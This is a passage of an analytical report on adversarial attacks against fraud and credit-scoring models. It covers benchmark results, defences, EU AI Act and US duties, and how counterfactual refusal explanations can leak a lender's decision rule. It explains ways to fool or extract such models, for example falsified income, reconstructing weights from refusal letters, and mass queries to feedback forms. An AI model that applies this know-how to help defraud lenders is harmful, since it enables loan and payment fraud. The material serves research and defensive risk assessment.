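The results don't settle the question. Freezing features barely reduced the number of decisions the attack changed, as one would expect if it could still change the strongest predictor. But the attack had already reversed the whole ranking, so it may have been strong enough to succeed without that predictor. In the earlier Lending Club tests, CAPGD changed none of the 19 features that the platform controls and still got 99.7% of the bad loans past one network, though with a different kind of budget. The attack could therefore plausibly change many decisions under C2 even with the interest rate frozen.

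It is also unclear whether the loan's purpose is checked. The paper describes the category repair only for payments, and the only category rule it names for loans concerns the term. Without such a check, some of the 2,832 valid loans could have a purpose recorded as 0.9 car and 0.1 wedding.

### Which model looks best

CAPGD can't attack XGBoost, so FraudBench compares the three models under Square Attack. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) designed this attack for images. It uses random search and requires only the model's scores.

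1. Pick a random square of pixels and push their values to the edge of the budget.
2. Keep the change if it lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer, and otherwise undo it.
3. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares, and stop as soon as the decision is wrong.

The squares suit networks that process neighbouring pixels together. Neighbouring columns in a loan table may be unrelated, so the attack loses that advantage, and a search designed for tables could well do more damage.

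The table gives PR-AUC under the attack.

| Data | Model | Unconstrained | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | Neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 |
| IEEE-CIS | XGBoost | 0.037 | 0.548 |
| IEEE-CIS | Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 |
| Lending Club | Neural network | 0.121 | 0.305 |
| Lending Club | XGBoost | 0.179 | 0.360 |
| Lending Club | Ensemble | 0.139 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | Neural network | 0.003 | 0.625 |
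| Sparkov | XGBoost | 0.109 | 0.678 |
| Sparkov | Ensemble | 0.074 | 0.507 |

On the IEEE-CIS payments, the neural network ranks first of the three models in the unconstrained test and XGBoost ranks last, but filtering swaps their positions. On the loans, XGBoost ranks first in the unconstrained test, and the ensemble ranks first after filtering. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the choice of test can change which model a bank would select.

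The filtered column hardly measures robustness, because the network's filtered scores of 0.432, 0.305 and 0.625 are almost identical to its scores without an attack, 0.433, 0.308 and 0.626. The ranking therefore changes mostly because one column measures performance under an impossible attack and the other measures ordinary performance. The unconstrained ranking isn't much use either. On the IEEE-CIS payments, XGBoost did no better than random guessing, which would score 0.035, and the winning network lost three quarters of its score. A bank would want to know which model best resists valid attacks, but FraudBench did not run Square Attack with the rules built in.

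The number of decisions an attack changes depends on how close a model's scores are to the decision threshold, as well as on how easily the attack can move them. On the loans, the unconstrained attack changed about 2,797 of the network's decisions but only 290 of XGBoost's, although both models ended up ranking borrowers worse than chance. The network's training gave extra weight to defaults, which probably put more of its scores near the threshold.

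### HopSkipJump and attacks without a budget

Some attacks estimate a missing gradient by changing one feature slightly and measuring how the score changes. On trees the estimate is close to zero and, according to *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, the resulting steps are little better than noise. HopSkipJump (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019, *HopSkipJumpAttack*) avoids this problem by working at the decision boundary, and it needs only the model's decisions.

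It starts with any record that gets the wrong decision and moves it towards the original until it reaches the boundary. There it tries B small random steps u₁, …, u_B of size δ and estimates which way the wrong decisions lie:

direction ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b,

where φ is +1 if the step leads to a wrong decision and −1 if it doesn't. The attack takes a step in that direction, moves back towards the original until it reaches the boundary again, and repeats.

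Because the attack takes so long to run, FraudBench used it only on XGBoost, and not on every dataset.

| Data | Square Attack | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| European card data | 0.774 | 0.002 | 3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.037 | 0.060 | 2 |
| Lending Club | 0.179 | 0.185 | 1 |

The two attacks produce roughly similar results on the last two datasets but opposite results on the European card data, where HopSkipJump's 0.002 is about as bad as guessing. This is probably because HopSkipJump has no fixed limit on how much it can change a record. It searches for the smallest change that makes the model wrong but accepts a large one if it finds nothing smaller, whereas Square Attack must keep its changes within 0.1. If FraudBench counted records changed by more than that, the 0.002 shows only that the model is wrong on some possible inputs, which is true of almost any model.

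A November 2026 study, *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026), tested attacks on CatBoost, another gradient-boosted tree model, using network-intrusion data. Ordinary HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the model's decisions, but it put values as high as 247,739 in category columns that should contain 0 or 1. A penalty for invalid and distant records reduced the rate to 0.12%. A version of the attack that repaired the categories at the end changed 42.9% of decisions, and the penalty did not lower that rate.

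Silva and colleagues combine such rates into a robustness score from 0 to 100. In the worst case, the model scored 73 with the ordinary attacks, which they class as robust, and 13 with the constrained ones, which they class as not robust. This supports FraudBench's main argument with a different model and data. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the 13 comes from an extra attack designed for tables, which had no counterpart among the ordinary ones. Without that attack, the same formula gives about 56. The model also had only four features, and the attacks could change all of them, so the study doesn't test what happens when some are frozen.

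### Defences under C2

FraudBench tested two defences for the network and compared them with the ensemble. The table gives PR-AUC under C2.

| Data | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping outliers | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training raised PR-AUC on the loans from 0.105 to 0.316. On the IEEE-CIS payments, where the attack had done little harm, the gain was 0.041, not much larger than the variation between runs.

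On the loans, the trained network scored higher under attack (0.316) than the ordinary network did without an attack (0.308), and the same happened on the IEEE-CIS payments. Training may have improved the network in general, or the network may have learned to recognise altered records, as the models in the Twente study apparently did. The trained network's score on unaltered loans would help to distinguish between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it. The test also used the same attack as the training, at the same strength.

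The clipping defence limits each numerical feature to three standard deviations from its average. It had little chance of working, because the attack moves a feature by only a tenth of a standard deviation and rarely creates an outlier. Clipping did harm on the payments, perhaps because an unusually large amount is a sign of fraud and clipping hides how large it was.

The ensemble's scores are the hardest to interpret. CAPGD can't attack the XGBoost part of the ensemble, and the benchmark's list of experiments includes Square Attack only in the unconstrained and filtered versions. The paper doesn't explain which attack produced the ensemble's C2 results. On the IEEE-CIS payments, the ensemble scored 0.030 under C2 but 0.063 under the unconstrained Square Attack, even though C2's rules and frozen features should make attacks harder. The C2 attack may have been stronger, or it may not have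 applied the C2 limits to the ensemble. Until that is clear, a bank shouldn't reject ensembles because of these figures.

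## Legal duties of lenders, and what reasons for refusal reveal

BGL BNP Paribas chose to let researchers attack its overdraft model. Neither European nor American rules clearly require other lenders to run such a test. But both give refused applicants a right to some explanation, and a good explanation contains much of what an attacker would want to know.

### Which bank models the AI Act covers

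The EU's 2024 AI Act puts strict duties on *high-risk* systems, many of which it lists by use in Annex III. Point 5(b) of that annex, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers systems that "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except those that detect financial fraud. A model that scores private borrowers is therefore high-risk, while a card-fraud detector is not. A model that scores only companies also falls outside point 5(b).

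The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these categories. According to the law firm William Fry, a broad-purpose system is high-risk as a whole if even one of its uses is. So a bank that used one model to judge both fraud and creditworthiness probably couldn't rely on the exception. In examples from the Commission's *Essential Services*, a credit agency's scores are in scope even if another company makes the decision, but a system that only monitors existing loans is out of scope.

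The Act also exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence a decision. This exemption will rarely help lenders, even though the ECB found that credit models mostly support a human decision-maker. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, notes that a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, and estimating from personal data whether someone will repay is profiling in almost any sense.

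According to the Act's recital on credit scoring, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these models are regulated because they determine people's access to money, housing, electricity and telephone services, and may discriminate. These reasons are about harm to applicants. They have little to do with most of the attacks researchers have tested, because an applicant who lies to get a loan mainly harms the lender.

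### What Article 15 requires

Article 15, printed in full in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 requires them to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Technical measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, defined as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

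Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that what researchers call "adversarial robustness" mostly corresponds to cybersecurity in the Act, which uses "robustness" to mean resistance to accidents. They read the duty on accidents as stricter than the duty on attacks, perhaps because a provider controls its own errors better than it controls attackers. Article 15(2) calls for benchmarks of accuracy and robustness but doesn't mention cybersecurity, so a benchmark might satisfy it without testing any attacks.

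Paragraph 5 also mentions only technical solutions, whereas paragraph 4 requires organisational measures too. This suits lending poorly, because checking payslips or reviewing a random sample of approvals may stop more attacks than retraining the model would. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act separately requires companies using a high-risk system to take organisational measures to follow the system's instructions.

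It is unclear whether a loan applicant counts as an unauthorised third party, because the lender invites applicants to submit data. A hacker who rewrites payment histories clearly does, and an applicant who invents an income probably does too. But an applicant who makes real purchases to raise a score has broken no rule.

To identify weaknesses specific to AI, Nolte and colleagues suggest asking whether the weakness would disappear if rules written by people replaced the learned model. A false income would fool a hand-written rule as easily as a random forest, so it does not exploit a weakness specific to AI. A book purchase that makes a neural network predict repayment does exploit one. On this reading, the clause on adversarial examples covers the book purchase but not the false income, although far more applicants could lie about their income.

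Article 15 doesn't explicitly require a lender to attack its own model. Article 13 comes closer, because it requires a provider's instructions to state the level of cybersecurity for which the provider has tested and validated the system, but it doesn't specify the test. A provider could use a test as weak as FraudBench's filtered one and report that almost no attacks got through. The Act does explicitly require documented adversarial testing for general-purpose models with systemic risk, under Article 55.

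Technical standards are meant to supply the missing detail. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies with the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to finish by 30 April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

### When the duties begin

Article 15 does not yet apply to credit-scoring models. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, a date that AKOS's guidance still uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the whole Act is expected to take effect in 2028.

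The Act will apply to models already in use by December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. A bank could therefore keep an old, easily fooled model without meeting Article 15, but would have to comply if it replaced that model with a more robust one. Routine retraining on newer data may well not count as a significant change, though this depends on how authorities interpret the rule.

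Fraud detectors are exempt from point 5(b) but not from all regulation. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to test their computer systems and selected large institutions to undergo simulated attacks at least every three years. It doesn't specifically require testers to try payments designed to fool a fraud model.

### American guidance and refusal notices

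In April 2026, three American bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), explains that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it. The Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026) introduces the same guidance, which the supervisors expect to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

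The new guidance covers ordinary learned models but excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC bulletin's summary of validation includes checking that a model is conceptually sound and comparing its predictions with outcomes, but doesn't mention deliberate manipulation. That comparison could expose an attack, but only after the borrowers had defaulted. The agencies announced a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, so they may yet address attacks.

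In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Lenders must say more than that the applicant's score was too low. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender may name a factor without explaining how it counted against them.

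One method accepted under the commentary is to compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed. The invented scoring model from the first section refused an applicant with z = 0.5 because passing required a z of 0 or less. Suppose applicants who just pass have the average contributions to z shown here.

| Feature | Applicant | Just approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
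| Amount requested | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of card limit in use | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Yearly income | −1.6 | −1.7 | 0.1 |

The largest difference is in card use, so the lender would give that as the first reason. The applicant learns which feature to change, but not by how much.

### When an explanation is also an attack

A *counterfactual explanation* does tell the applicant how far. An example is "with 2,000 less debt you would have been approved". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because a lender can give one without publishing its model. In its simplest form, the lender looks for

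x′ = argmin d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = "approve",

where x is the refused application, f is the model and d measures the size of the change. Ghamizi and colleagues set essentially the same problem for an attacker on the overdraft system.

For the applicant in the invented example, changing one feature at a time gives three counterfactuals.

| Change only | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Amount requested | 24,000 euros | 14,000 euros |
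| Share of card limit in use | 70% | 53% |
| Yearly income | 40,000 euros | 52,500 euros |

The applicant could pay off part of the card debt or falsely claim to earn 52,500 euros. The model can't distinguish an honest change from a false one. Whether the new record is an adversarial example depends on its truth and, as with any gaming of a score, on whether the applicant has become more likely to repay.

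One refusal letter with the table's exact figures also reveals the lender's whole decision rule. On the model's 0-to-1 scales, the three changes are 0.25, 0.167 and 0.125. Each equals 0.5 divided by the size of the feature's weight, so the weights must be in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4. The three changed applications all lie on the boundary between approval and refusal, and three such points determine a plane. For any linear model with n features that all affect the score, n such counterfactuals are enough to reveal the rule.

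A random forest has a more complicated boundary, so one letter reveals much less. But Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs showed in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) that an attacker can use such explanations to train accurate copies of a model. A broker with hundreds of refused clients would learn from each letter roughly where the boundary lies, whereas a refusal without an explanation reveals only which side of it the client is on.

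*PermuteAttack* (2020) uses an adversarial search to explain credit scorecards. Like CoEvA2, it uses a genetic algorithm, so it works on any classifier, including tree models. It looks for a record that could plausibly come from the same distribution as the real data but that the model classifies differently from the applicant's.

*PermuteAttack* also proposes using these counterfactuals to find regions where a model performs badly, and treats adversarial examples as a matter of model risk as well as security. A lender could therefore limit the search to things an applicant can really improve and use the results in refusal letters. It could also use the same program to search over whatever an applicant can falsify, to find where it needs to check documents.

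A plausible record may still be useless as advice. A refused applicant of 25 can't become 35, even if many approved applicants are that age. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), Ustun, Spangher and Liu define *recourse* as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features they can act on. In *Best Practices for Responsible Machine Learning in Credit Scoring* (2024), Valdrighi, Ribeiro and colleagues want explanations to suggest such actions, for example renegotiating debts or improving the ratio of income to debt. The lender can confirm a renegotiated debt with the creditor, but recommending a better ratio is riskier because an applicant can raise the reported ratio by overstating income.

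European law may lead lenders to explain refusals with counterfactuals. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman refused a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. It held that data protection law entitled her to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not meet this requirement. Telling her how much different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, the data protection authority or court must weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

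Some lenders may disclose even more before the decision. The European Commission says point 5(b) does not cover a tool that gives applicants "dynamic feedback on how specific answers may influence the likelihood of approval". If such a tool queried the real scoring model and allowed unlimited attempts, anyone could use it to get the probabilities that search-based attacks need. These attacks try thousands of candidates per loan, and a program could submit that many to an unprotected web form in an afternoon. Limiting the number of attempts, or giving only rough answers, would make such attacks much harder.

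### Should lenders keep their scores secret?

The case for secrecy is that applicants can exploit what they learn. In the Kenyan experiment by Björkegren and colleagues, disclosure made standard scoring rules much less accurate. Rules designed to account for manipulation lost far less accuracy. This supports the opposing view that a score ruined by disclosure relies on the wrong features.

*Strategic Classification* shows how a lender can plan for disclosure. The lender announces a rule f, and each applicant then changes their record x to the x′ that maximises the benefit of approval minus the cost c(x, x′) of the change. The lender picks the rule that will be most accurate after applicants respond.

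Suppose applicants have whole-number scores from 0 to 100, and those at 60 or above deserve a loan. Applicants find it worth the effort to raise their scores by up to 10 points, but no more. If the lender announces a threshold of 60, everyone from 50 to 59 moves up and gets a loan they shouldn't. If it announces 70, applicants from 60 to 69 move up to 70, while those at 59 or below would need more than 10 points and don't try. The lender then approves exactly the applicants who deserve loans, even though the rule is public.

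But applicants from 60 to 69 must now pay for a meaningless improvement or be refused a loan they deserve. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Milli, Miller and colleagues call this cost to good applicants the social burden and show that it rises as the lender makes its rule more resistant to gaming.

Secrecy has costs of its own, because applicants guess at the rule and may guess wrongly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* gives a condition under which keeping a rule secret makes the lender less accurate. Let Δ_f(x) be the record that applicant x submits in response to rule f, and let f̂ be the rule applicants believe in when f is secret. If y is the correct decision, the lender's error is

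err(f, f̂) = P( f(Δ_f̂(x)) ≠ y ).

With disclosure, applicants respond to the true rule and the error is err(f, f). The *price of opacity* is err(f, f̂) − err(f, f). Let E be the set of applicants whose decision differs between the two cases. Then, leaving out a term the paper adds for learning the rule from limited data,

if P(E) > 2 · err(f, f), the price of opacity is positive.

There are only two possible decisions, so exactly one of them is right for each applicant in E. Secrecy corrects a mistake for some of these applicants, but they make up at most err(f, f) of all applicants, because the decision for each of them is wrong under disclosure. For the rest of E, secrecy turns a correct decision into a mistake. The price of opacity is therefore at least P(E) − 2 · err(f, f).

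In the example, suppose the lender keeps the threshold of 70 secret and applicants believe it is 60. Those who score from 60 to 69 see no reason to raise their scores, so the lender refuses them. If they make up 15% of applicants, and the imperfect score would lead the lender to misjudge 5% of all applicants even with disclosure, secrecy raises the error rate by at least 5 percentage points.

The theorem compares the same rule with and without disclosure. A lender that keeps its rule secret could instead set the threshold at 60, which would work well if applicants did not know how to raise their scores. If they guessed correctly, those scoring 50 to 59 would get loans too. The theorem therefore shows that secrecy can backfire, but not that a lender should always publish its rule. It also treats the correct decision for each applicant as fixed, so it leaves out people who use an explanation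 to become better borrowers.

When Kireev and colleagues dropped every feature that applicants can manipulate from a model of the Home Credit loans, it did little better than guessing, and a lender using it would refuse more honest borrowers. Secrecy is easier to justify for fraud detection than for credit scoring, because a thief is not entitled to learn how to get the next payment through. But an honest customer whose card is blocked still needs a way to have the decision reviewed.

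The risk of explaining a loan refusal depends largely on whether the lender can verify the change it asks for. If a credit bureau confirms that an applicant has paid off 2,000 euros of debt, the applicant really does have less to repay, and the explanation has done the lender little harm. But if a model refused someone because of their email provider, disclosing that reason would let the next applicant get around it by opening a new account in minutes. An American lender couldn't substitute a safer reason, because it must give the reasons that actually counted.
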